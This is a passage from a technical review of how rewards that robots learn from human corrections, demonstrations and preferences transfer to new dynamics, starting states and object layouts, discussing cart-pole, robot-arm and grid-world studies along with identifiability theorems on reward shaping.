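In the usual version of the task, every step with the pole up earns the same reward, so the robot can't tell from the reward that the pole has begun to tip. A learned reward that falls as the pole leaves the familiar states would provide that information, and could lead to a good policy sooner even if some of its details were wrong. The comparison therefore reflects both how easily a robot can learn from a reward and how well the reward represents the task, and only the latter shows what the corrections taught.

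Under the taught conditions, SOAP's learned reward reached only about 80% of the engineered reward's result, but it slightly beat the engineered reward when the cart started in a new position. The new start probably changed how hard it was to learn from each reward, since moving the cart can't have made the learned reward more accurate.

Even so, the cart-pole reward evidently captured enough of the task to train a balancing policy under all four changed conditions. A badly wrong reward, such as one that favoured a tilted pole, would have failed however easy it was to optimise. It is much less clear how close the policy came to the best one.

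### How demanding was a doubled mass?

A test of transfer should include a change that makes a copied policy fail. Celemin and Kober state that all four changes did this, but they give no separate score for the taught policy. The first episodes of the warm-start runs nearly provide one. It is less clear that the changes in mass were severe.

The physics can be worked out for the common textbook version of the task, which has a cart of 1 kg, a pole of 0.1 kg and a distance ℓ of 0.5 m from the hinge to the pole's middle. Celemin and Kober don't give their own values. For a small tilt θ, in radians, the pole's angular acceleration is approximately

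[(M + m)gθ − F] / [ℓ(4(M + m)/3 − m)],

where M is the cart's mass, m is the pole's mass, g is gravity and F is the push on the cart in the direction of the tilt. With the textbook values this comes to 15.8θ − 1.46F. Doubling the pole's mass changes it to 16.8θ − 1.43F, so the tilt counts for about 6% more and the push for about 2% less. Doubling the cart's mass gives 15.2θ − 0.74F, which halves the effect of every push.

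To bring the pole back, a policy that pushes in proportion to the tilt must supply more than (M + m)g newtons per radian. That is 10.8 for the original system, 11.8 with the heavier pole and 20.6 with the heavier cart. If the taught policy had pushed at twice the original minimum, with some damping, it would have caught the heavier pole easily and the heavier cart only just. (This leaves out the need to keep the cart on its track.)

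If the simulation was similar to the textbook one, a sound policy should have kept the heavier pole balanced. The taught policy dropped it at once, which points more to a fragile policy than to a demanding test. Corrections from only two fixed starts would explain the fragility, and an unfamiliar starting state in the test might too. Corrections from more varied starts might have produced a policy that needed no retraining.

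The heavier pole is also a weak test for an entangled reward, because behaviour that suited the old pole would nearly suit the new one. The heavier cart is a better test because it roughly doubles the push the robot needs. But the score still counts only the steps during which the pole stays up, so a policy that balances jerkily scores as well as one that balances the way the person would have wanted.

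The 50 runs per condition may also make the sample seem larger than it is. They show how much the outcome depends on chance during retraining, but they all used rewards from the same two rounds of teaching. Celemin and Kober describe a single teaching process and don't give the number of teachers. Another person, or the same person on another day, would have produced different early failures and perhaps a reward that trained much better or much worse.

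### A robot arm with two joints locked

The second task used a real seven-joint KUKA iiwa arm with a camera at its end. An object moved on a screen in front of the arm, and the robot had to keep it in the centre of the camera's image. The policy set the joint velocities from the object's position and velocity in the image. Each episode lasted 600 steps, or 20 seconds, and the object always followed the same path, with three stops of a few seconds. The teaching took 17 episodes in the first round and 23 in the second round.

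Celemin and Kober then locked two of the joints that the taught policy used, so the robot had to find a way to track the object with its other joints. Locking a joint changes what an action does to the arm, so it counts as a change of dynamics in a broad sense. But they didn't change the mass or length of any link, so the test doesn't show how well the reward would work with a heavier arm.

They retrained the robot 20 times on each reward, for 100 episodes each time. The engineered reward was

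r = −100√(x² + y²),

where x and y give the object's position relative to the centre of the image and run from −1 to 1. Judged by this formula, the policies trained on SOAP's reward did best on average, and better than those trained on the formula itself. Celemin and Kober suggest that the learned reward was more informative than the engineered one. As with the pole, though, a lead of this kind shows faster learning within a limited number of episodes and can't show a more accurate account of the task.

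SOAP's policies got worse at first, then improved. Celemin and Kober think some policies initially moved the object to the corners of the image because the reward was misleadingly high there. The robot recovered because the reward was even higher at the centre, but a learning algorithm that explored less might have left the object in a corner. In a run for which they plotted both the learned and engineered rewards, the two improved almost in step after the first episodes.

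The robot-arm test separates the reward from the policy more cleanly than the cart-pole test does. The taught policy relied on joints that no longer moved, so it couldn't be used as a warm start, and anything the robot retained from the teaching had to come through the reward. However, the designers had made the transfer easier. To match the engineered reward, they gave the learned one only features of the object's position in the image, so it could not represent joints, speeds or effort. The corrections had to show where the object belonged in the image, which stays the same whichever joints the arm uses.

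### Later tests with corrections

Later studies seem not to have repeated the change of mass, but some have moved the start, the goal or the objects after teaching. In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) had 14 people teach a real Franka arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. After the robot moved, the person could guide the arm through the whole motion they would have preferred, and the robot updated its reward by the difference in features between the two motions. To plan in a new layout, the robot searched for the best point to pass through between start and goal.

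In the first experiment, participants taught the robot whatever preferences they liked, and most were then satisfied with its motion in new layouts without giving another demonstration. In the second, everyone taught the robot to pass on its own side of the obstacle, keep well away from it and stay high above the table. Half the participants taught in the first of three layouts and half in the third, so the second was new for every robot. Avaei and colleagues measured the average distance between the robot's path and the participant's demonstrations in each layout, as a fraction of the distance from start to goal.

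| Layout | Start to goal | Error as a fraction | Error in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.08 m | 0.14 | 15 |
| Second (new for every robot) | 0.74 m | 0.20 | 15 |
| Third | 0.88 m | 0.17 | 15 |

Multiplying the fractions by the distances removes the difference between the layouts, so by this measure the robots did no worse in the layout that none of them had trained in. The second layout looks hardest when the fractions are compared on their own.

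The comparison paths had errors of 0.23 to 0.39, but the researchers had designed each of them to violate one of the three preferences. A fairer comparison would have been with the demonstrated motion, stretched to fit the new start and goal. The researchers did compare their method with one that adapts copied motions, but only qualitatively and in simulation. Their reward also included hand-tuned terms for short paths and for avoiding collisions, so some of the good behaviour in new layouts came from those terms rather than from the corrections. The study can't show much about changes in mass either, because a separate controller moved the arm along the planned path, and a heavier load would mainly have tested that controller.

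Moving an object can expose a fault in a learned reward that changing the starting state may miss. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, taught several models to keep a robot arm away from a laptop by moving the arm from bad positions to better ones. An irrelevant cup stood beside the laptop. When the researchers moved the laptop, every model still heavily penalized the area where the laptop and cup had been. Moving the arm away from the laptop had also moved it away from the cup and that part of the table.

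They then tried a different kind of correction, in which the robot repeats its motion and the teacher moves the laptop until the motion is acceptable. One model, which described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, learned approximately the right cost from these corrections. The other models still failed or marked too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown whether ordinary users' corrections would be as helpful.

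Other recent work with corrections does not fully test transfer. Jin and colleagues tested their directional method on a real quadrotor, which learned to fly through a gate after three corrections but flew from the same start each time. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained new policies on rewards learned from simulated corrections, but in unchanged environments. Across the kinds of feedback they tried, the correlation between a learned reward and the true one poorly predicted how well the new policies performed. This is a reason to judge a learned reward by retraining on it, as Celemin and Kober did, and not only by comparing its scores with the true ones.

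Wang and Fitzgerald's *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) had the most participants of these studies, using 876 corrections from 120 people. The learned value functions worked about as well for people whose corrections were not used in training, judged by how well they identified the person's goal and predicted the time of the next correction. Wang and Fitzgerald left controlling a robot to future work.

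When the environment or the user's preferences change, *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) collects new corrections and trains a model to adjust the existing policy's actions, instead of learning a reward from the corrections. This avoids the risk of optimising a wrong reward, but someone has to correct the robot again after each change.

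## New starting states and newly trained policies

A robot that starts somewhere new may soon reach states on which the teacher gave no feedback. A policy trained from scratch can reach such states even from the old starting position, because it acts badly at first and the teacher may never have judged behaviour that bad. In both cases, the learned reward has to extrapolate from the states the robot visited during teaching. Arora and Doshi expect that a learned reward will probably just need to be extended to new states, but extending it is much of the difficulty. Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations, or from preferences that a program generated from a known reward. Only one of the main studies, on a laptop that moves, uses corrections.

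### How a policy finds the errors in a reward

Write J(π) for the total true reward that a policy π collects from a given start, and Ĵ(π) for its total under the learned reward, on the same scale. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the policy that retraining produces. The regret of π̂ then splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

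The first bracket is how much the learned reward undervalues the best behaviour. The second is the search error, which is above zero only if retraining missed a policy with a higher learned score. The third is how much the learned reward overvalues the behaviour that retraining produced.

If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε in every state and the search finds a policy that is optimal for that reward, the regret over T steps is at most 2εT. This bound is not guaranteed if the reward is accurate only in the states that the feedback covered, because the new policy may leave those states, and optimisation tends to push it out of them. Optimisation favours states that the learned reward scores too high and avoids states that it scores too low, so the errors the policy encounters are overestimates.

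Suppose there are 200 uncovered states, and the learned reward in each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is zero, but the largest of the 200 is typically about 2.7. If that is more than the robot can earn from the right behaviour, the best policy under the learned reward is to go to the state with the largest error and stay there.

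Errors can also be systematic. Suppose every lesson with the cart begins to the right of the target and ends at it, so the cart's position x, measured from the target, is never negative. Each motion in the lessons then gets the same score under the reward −|x| as under −x. A robot that optimises −x drives the cart past the target and keeps going left, because its reward keeps rising. This happens even when the cart starts where it did in the lessons.

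### New starts and new goals

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied how well rewards learned from demonstrations could train policies for new starting states. In its simplest task, a point moves across a plane to a goal in the centre. The four demonstrations came in from the four corners, forming an X. The researchers trained new policies from starting points between the arms of the X, where no demonstration had been.

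Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one of the methods compared, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's states from the robot's and uses its output to build a reward. This raises the reward of demonstrated states and lowers the reward of other states that the robot visits. On the plane, the learned reward looked like a bright X on a dark background. From the old starts, a new policy trained on this reward finished 0.08 from the goal on average, but from the new starts it finished 0.53 away. The standard error was 0.78, so the three runs must have differed widely.

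AIRL's reward did peak near the goal. When Szot and colleagues trained the policy for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, it came within 0.08 of the goal from the new starts too, so most of the failure was search error. Away from the X, the reward was low almost everywhere, so the policy had little to guide it until it reached one of the arms by chance.

Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by what a policy learns from it. The robot first tries out its current policy and improves it slightly according to the current reward. The method then compares the improved policy's actions with the demonstrator's:

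θ′ = θ + αg(θ, ψ)

L(ψ) = average of (π(s; θ′) − a)² over the demonstrated states s and actions a

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and ψ for the reward's. The direction g is the change in θ that would raise the learned reward on the robot's own attempts, and α is a step size. The method calculates how L would change if the learned reward for those attempts were different, and adjusts ψ to reduce L.

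Since g depends on the reward in every state the robot has just visited, the robot's clumsy attempts far from the demonstrations also help shape the reward. On the plane, this produced a bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal, and new policies run from the new starts finished 0.04 from the goal. Exploration thus extends the learned reward to states the demonstrations don't cover, but only to those the robot visits.

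The method also adjusts the reward to suit one policy as that policy learns, so the reward may not be enough to train another. With an obstacle in the way, the policy trained alongside BC-IRL's reward ended 0.08 from the goal. New policies trained on the finished reward ended 0.62 from the goal when they began in the old starting states and 0.79 from it when they began in new ones. New policies trained on AIRL's reward did worse, ending 1.42 from the goal in both cases.

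They also tested a simulated seven-joint arm, which had 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides. The test goals came from cubes with sides of 25, 40 and 55 cm, with the demonstration cube either included or cut out. The demonstration cube fills less than 5% of the largest test cube. The starting states also varied more widely in the tests. The researchers either trained a new policy on the learned reward, used the old policy without further training, or continued training the old policy on the learned reward. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

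| Test goals | BC-IRL: reward | BC-IRL: policy | BC-IRL: both | AIRL: reward | AIRL: policy | AIRL: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm cube | 100 | 94 | 100 | 96 | 89 | 92 |
| 40 cm cube | 100 | 70 | 100 | 94 | 57 | 81 |
| 55 cm cube | 76 | 48 | 80 | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| 25 cm, old cube removed | 100 | 87 | 100 | 98 | 74 | 5 |
| 40 cm, old cube removed | 100 | 70 | 100 | 88 | 58 | 17 |
| 55 cm, old cube removed | 78 | 49 | 76 | 34 | 42 | 21 |

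With BC-IRL, retraining on the learned reward always beat reusing the old policy, but with AIRL it did so only in the two smaller cubes. In the largest cube, a policy trained on AIRL's reward did slightly worse than the old policy, so a learned reward does not necessarily transfer better than a policy.

The most surprising result is that continuing to train AIRL's old policy on the learned reward cut its success rate on those goals from 74% to 5%. A new policy trained on the same reward reached 98%, so the reward alone cannot have caused the drop. Szot and colleagues don't explain it. A warm start helped in Celemin and Kober's cart-pole tests, so its effect evidently depends on the method or the task.

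Adding more demonstrations of the same kind helped BC-IRL little. With five demonstrations instead of 100, it still reached all the goals in the 40 cm cube and 69% of those in the 55 cm cube. The other 95 had goals in the same small cube as the first five, so they added few new kinds of state.

### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

During teaching, a policy and a reward can improve together. If the policy drifts into a state that the reward scores too high, the teacher's next judgements can lower that score. When a new policy is trained after teaching has ended, the teacher no longer corrects such errors. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call it a relearning failure when a reward worked for the policy trained alongside it but cannot train a new one.

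The researchers generated preferences from a known reward and used them to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that should move fast with little effort. They learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. They varied how long the policy trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

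More practice during teaching produced a better policy, but new policies trained afterwards were worse, probably because of the mix of clips compared. With 8 million steps, the policy practises for 160,000 steps between rounds and soon runs well, so most comparisons are between two good runs. With 1 million steps, it improves more slowly, and the comparisons cover bad, middling and good running. A new policy starts by running badly, and comparisons between good runs give little information about which of two poor attempts is better.

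Corrections might create the same gap in another way. Celemin and Kober's teacher could learn to step in before the pole fell. As a teacher gets better at preventing failures, the robot has fewer examples from which to learn how bad failures are.

McKinney and colleagues' second task shows the effect false peaks can have. A wall with a two-cell gap divided a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half. The robot earned reward for staying inside, and the policy trained during teaching usually stayed there, so the learned reward for many outside cells was close to a guess. The researchers calculated the new policies directly from the learned reward instead of training them by trial and error, which largely rules out search error as an explanation.

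When the reward was a single neural network, some new policies did much better than the policy trained during teaching, and nearly as many did much worse, earning almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the one trained during teaching. Using one network or the average of five made little difference to the policy trained during teaching, so testing only that policy would not have revealed the problem.

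Averaging works because the five networks tend to have different false peaks. In the earlier example with 200 uncovered states, averaging five independent errors would reduce the largest error from about 2.7 to 1.2. Real networks trained on overlapping data share some of their errors, so averaging them would help less.

The effect of extra practice did not appear in a smaller, 10-by-10 grid. McKinney and colleagues think that in such a simple setting the policy either finds the best behaviour in every round or explores so little that teaching fails altogether. They also caution that remedies that worked in their small experiments may not work at larger scale.

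*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) also reports relearning failures with rewards learned from demonstrations. The researchers used a standard method to learn a reward for each of several simulated bodies, from 100 expert runs per body. They then trained new policies on those rewards without changing anything else. On a four-legged body called Ant, the new policies ended with a negative true reward. On the other bodies, they stopped improving well short of the expert.

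Older methods trained a policy to completion after every change to the reward, which exposed any reward that could not train a policy. Newer methods save time by changing the reward and the policy a little at a time. Sapora and colleagues restored part of this check by occasionally restarting the policy from scratch during teaching. They also kept the runs of all past policies as examples of what not to do, and averaged five rewards. New policies then did much better, though on some bodies they needed a lot of training.

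To speed this up, Sapora and colleagues added potential shaping. Using the expert's estimate of future reward from each state as the shaping term slowed learning on three of the four bodies. They suspect that the estimate was accurate only in states the expert visited, and a new policy starts in other states. They had more success with a shaping term that they evolved over 300 generations of 64 candidates. Each candidate had to be trained separately, so the approach is practical only with a simulator that needs little compute.

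Narrow feedback can also damage a reward that used to work. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) started with a reward that had taught a simulated arm to close a drawer, then adjusted it with 200 generated preferences for closing it from the right. Ordinary fine-tuning left high reward in only a small region, and the robot could push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. The paper's alternative freezes the original reward network and learns a small addition to it. On this task, its combined score for closing the drawer and doing so in the preferred way was on average 19% higher than with the other methods.

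The shortage of bad examples also affects recent, larger reward models for robots. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three such models, trained mainly on successful behaviour, scored unsafe contact, poor execution and superficial shortcuts higher than people would. Adding even a modest amount of real bad behaviour to the data brought the scores closer to people's judgements.

### Features that merely accompanied success

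Including bad examples in the training data does not always produce a reward that can train a good policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated as many as 52,326 preferences between runs that ranged from expert to completely random. The tasks required a simulated arm to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. The learned rewards predicted preferences between unseen runs very well, but policies trained on them performed poorly.

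| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned score of the first policy | Learned score of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the main cause was the learned reward, not poor training. In every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one.

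In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between them fell along with the absolute distance. The learned reward relied on the signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, the same error as the cart that continues past its target.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Joint speed was slightly correlated with good runs in the data, so speed received a small positive weight in the reward. This does little harm while speeds stay in the usual range, but a policy can raise the speed far beyond that range, until it outweighs the rest of the reward. Random actions probably produce little sustained spinning, because the pushes largely cancel out, so the random runs would not have exposed the problem.

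Removing features unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant to the task but used wrongly in the learned reward. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for leaving the range of the training data, but the robot learned to exploit the penalty and did even worse.

Hiding a relevant feature caused a different failure. When the reward was learned without information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information missing, so the robot could do the task without observing the food but needed to observe it to learn what the person wanted.

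Accuracy on held-out preferences did little to predict these problems. With some kinds of noise in the preferences, a reward function with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. Held-out runs come from the same range of behaviour as the training runs, but the optimised policy goes outside that range.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so an agent may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Tien and colleagues point out that such an agent receives the true reward throughout training, so even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee that a policy will work once the coin moves. An agent that retrains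 after the move could avoid this, provided its reward is for reaching the coin.

### When an object moves

A feature that is right in the states where a person taught it can be wrong in others. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop. The laptop was in one place during training, so the training data don't show whether the robot should avoid the laptop, a nearby vase or that part of the table. After someone moves the laptop, the robot carries the coffee over it, and the person pushes the arm away.

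The robot first uses the confidence measure of Bobu and colleagues to check whether its existing features explain the push. If they do, only a weight is wrong, and the robot adjusts it. If they don't, the robot shifts both the planned and the corrected motion back by the distance the laptop moved, and checks again as if the laptop were still in its old place.

In the simulation, both features were zero for both motions at the laptop's new position, so they could not explain the push. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 for the planned motion and 18.6 for the corrected one, while the vase feature remained zero. The push had therefore reduced a feature that the robot could already measure. The robot attached that feature to the laptop and could then plan around the laptop's new position. If no feature had explained the shifted push, the robot would have inferred that one was missing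 and asked for demonstrations.

This distinction keeps the robot from adding a new feature every time something moves, which would give it more ways to misinterpret later corrections. However, the evidence is one worked example with no success rates. The method assumes that each push concerns a single feature, and the robot has to know which object moved or try each in turn. The robot also has to make a mistake before anyone can correct it.

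In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to avoid the mistake by inferring why the person cares about the laptop. A language model compares a person's demonstrations with ordinary motions in the same scenes and describes the intention behind the difference, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. When new objects appear, the model uses this intention to identify which of them are equivalent to a familiar object. The robot then applies its old reward, without retraining it, as if the new object were the familiar one. If the person taught it to pack a paintbrush and the intention was to pack art supplies, modelling clay counts as a paintbrush, but a toothbrush does not.

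Amin and colleagues tested this on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects and random starts, goals and layouts. They measured how well GIFT predicted which of two motions the person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or by prompting a language model that wasn't given the intention.

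GIFT's reward was tested on predicting preferences, but Tien and colleagues' rewards passed that kind of test and still produced bad policies. In the tests on a real arm, GIFT's reward was used to choose among a few ready-made motions, so it remains open whether a policy optimised freely against it would exploit its errors. The method also depends on correct descriptions of the objects and on an intention at the right level of generality. For example, if the language model chose "painting supplies" instead of "art supplies", the robot would leave the clay behind.

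### Asking about what the teaching missed

A robot could also look for gaps in what it has been taught and ask about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people can attend to only so much at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife may be careful about the stove but inconsistent about the distance to other people. A standard method would then give that distance little weight.

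Before asking any questions, their robot sorts its features into three groups: well taught, poorly taught, and irrelevant to the task. It judges how well a feature was taught by how the feature varies in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then shows the person two motions and asks which is better. It picks the pair whose answer should tell it most about the weights. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the poorly taught features, so the two motions usually differ in those.

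In simulation, the learned reward's top-ranked motions were 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. If the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

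In a study with 12 people, asking targeted questions and telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about each improved the learned reward, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study did not test the sorting step. In the simulations, the explanations helped at first but could later hold learning back, because a person who considers only the distance to people gives no information about how to weigh it against the distance to a laptop.

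Answering questions was also much less physically demanding than guiding the arm by hand, which a separate group had done in an earlier study. People can watch bad motions in simulation, so the robot doesn't have to carry them out. Merker and colleagues chose simulation partly because a safety filter on a real robot would have let through only acceptable behaviour, recreating the shortage of bad examples that Tian and colleagues describe. But they judged the learned rewards by ranking a fixed set of smooth motions, so again no policy could exploit errors outside that set.

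### When a new start does no harm

None of these failures is inevitable. Suppose the person's reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already has, and the feedback has determined the weights. A feature such as x² is defined at every position, so weights learned from positions between 0 and 1 also hold at 200. The learned reward then doesn't undervalue the best behaviour or overvalue any other. If the planner also finds the optimum, the regret is zero from every starting state, as long as the dynamics stay the same.

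So when the features are known, the feedback has to cover the features but not every state. Suppose the track has a rough patch between 1.5 and 1.8 that the person wants the cart to cross gently, and the robot has a feature for pushing hard there. If every lesson starts at x = 1, that feature is zero in both the planned and the corrected motion, so its weight never changes. When the cart starts from x = 2, it will cross the patch using the designer's initial guess for that weight. Even one lesson from x = 2 might change the weight.

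Even the entangled reward from the worked example works from every starting state until the mass changes. Success from many new starting states is therefore weak evidence that a reward will work when the dynamics change.

The planner can still fail when the reward is correct. In Szot and colleagues' obstacle task, one hand-written reward gave credit only when the point reached the goal. It described the task correctly, but the policy trained on it came no closer to the goal. A second hand-written reward, which gave credit for all progress towards the goal, produced a better policy than the learned reward did.

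## What behaviour reveals about the reward

The entangled reward from the worked example, −2.618(u + 0.618x)², differs from the person's reward by a term that behaviour at mass 1 cannot reveal. Researchers have worked out which differences between rewards stay hidden and when they matter under other dynamics. Nearly all of their theorems are about demonstrations, often by an expert whose policy the learner knows exactly, so how far they apply to corrections is a separate question.

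### How a harmless term becomes a harmful one

Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential shaping adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts per step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is, as recounted in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). They also proved that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to do this if the designer knows nothing about the dynamics. The reason shaping preserves the best policy is easiest to see when γ is 1, as it is for the cart. A run gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so only the potentials of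 the first and last states remain. If all the runs start in one place and end at the target, shaping adds the same amount to each.

For the cart, take Φ(x) = −1.618x², which is minus the lowest cost still to come at mass 1. If x′ is the position the cart actually reaches after the push, the shaped reward is

−(x² + u²) − 1.618x′² + 1.618x².

This reward transfers to any mass. The number 1.618 came from a cart of mass 1, but any positive number would work in its place, because the shaping still adds the same amount to every run from a given start to the origin. A robot retrained on this reward at mass 0.25 would find the right rule, u = −0.236x.

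Now suppose the learned reward can depend only on the current state and action, like the weighted sum of x², u² and xu. It then has no place for x′. But at mass 1, x′ always equals x + u, so the learner can fit the same behaviour by using x + u instead:

−(x² + u²) − 1.618(x + u)² + 1.618x² = −x² − 2.618u² − 3.236xu = −2.618(u + 0.618x)²

This is the entangled reward. At mass 1, the two formulas give the same reward for every step, so no observation at that mass can distinguish them. At mass 0.25, a push of −0.618 from x = 1 takes the cart to −1.472. The formula with the actual next position gives that push a reward of −3.27, compared with 0.56 for the best push, which is −0.236. The formula with the substitution scores the −0.618 push as if the cart had landed at 0.382. It gives that push a reward of zero, its maximum, and gives the better push −0.38.

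Fu and colleagues describe the same substitution for any deterministic dynamics. When Φ is the value of each state under the best policy, as it is here, the substitution gives the advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. They call this function "heavily entangled" because it compares every action with the best policy for the training dynamics.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

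Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled for a set of dynamics if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove that a learned reward that explains the expert's policy is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward depends only on the state, the learner considers only such rewards, and the training dynamics meet a technical condition that links the states to each other. Restricting the learner to these rewards works because a shaping term that uses the predicted next state normally depends on the action, so a reward that depends only on the state cannot include it.

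They also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This can hold only if the true reward also depends only on the state. Otherwise the true reward is a counterexample, because it agrees with itself under any dynamics.

The person with the cart cares about the action because they dislike hard pushing. If the reward depended only on position, the best policy would be to push the cart straight to the highest-scoring position, since one push can take it anywhere. The gradual approach the person taught would fit only a reward that is equal at every position, and that reward would fit any other behaviour too. A reward that depends only on position therefore suits tasks where the person cares about where things end up, but it cannot represent preferences about effort.

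Celemin and Kober's rewards had this form in the robot-arm test and probably in the cart-pole test, which may help explain why they transferred. However, Fu and colleagues' theorem assumes an optimal demonstrator rather than a person who compares attempts.

The technical condition is hard to check, so Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose another. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the best policy, and let I be the identity matrix. They argue that a learned state-only reward equals the true one up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. They then treat P as a large random matrix and show that P − I almost certainly has this rank, because one of its singular values is zero and the others are close to 1.

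However, the condition does not guarantee transfer. Suppose there are two states, and every action leads to each of them with probability one half. P − I then has rank 1, as required, but the actions make no difference, so every state-only reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour, including the opposite of the true one. The error in the proof is that it averages an equation over the actions of the best policy. The equation has to hold for each action separately, and these separate requirements constrain the reward.

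A random matrix is also a poor model of most robots, which can only move to nearby states in one step. Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't establish their conclusion that when adversarial methods fail to transfer, the cause is the training algorithm and not the framework.

### How a small change can reverse a reward

Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses what unlimited demonstrations reveal about the reward under three models of the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator shows only which actions are best. In the other two models, the demonstrator acts with some randomness, so the action probabilities also give information about how good the worse actions are. If the demonstrator really behaves like one of these two models, a learned reward ranks all policies correctly as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay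 the same.

Even then, the learned reward can differ from the true reward in two ways that behaviour does not reveal. It can differ by potential shaping, or by moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around. During training the floor is slippery, so a robot that tries to move right lands on the square to the right or on one of the two squares diagonally beyond it, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way.

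Suppose one reward gives 1 for landing on any of those three squares. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. Each reward gives the negative of these values for the matching squares on the left, and 0 for landing directly above or below. On the slippery floor, every action has the same average under both rewards, so a demonstrator would behave identically. On a dry floor, the robot always lands on the square it aims for, so the first reward sends it right and the second sends it left.

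Skalse and Abate prove that, for any policy the learner observes, two rewards that both explain it can be as different as possible once the dynamics change. This holds for any change, however small, even if it affects only one state. The proof covers any model of the demonstrator in which behaviour stays the same when reward is moved among an action's possible outcomes without changing the expected reward under the original dynamics. All three standard models meet this condition.

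In the grid, the proof depends on a large reward when the change is small. If the robot slips only 1% of the time, the second reward must give 199 for a diagonal landing to make up for the −1 that the robot earns the rest of the time. A designer who limits the size of rewards, or who doesn't let them depend on the outcome of an action, excludes this pair. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, but it doesn't show that an ordinary learning method is likely to choose such a reward.

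Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount factor. Suppose a robot can go straight to its destination or stop at one place on the way. Suppose we add 90 to the reward for going to the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 and the two changes cancel. With a factor of 0.8, it counts as 80, so the changes raise the value of stopping by 10. Scaling up both changes can make this distortion arbitrarily large. This matters because designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and may choose a different one when they retrain.

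### Learning from two machines

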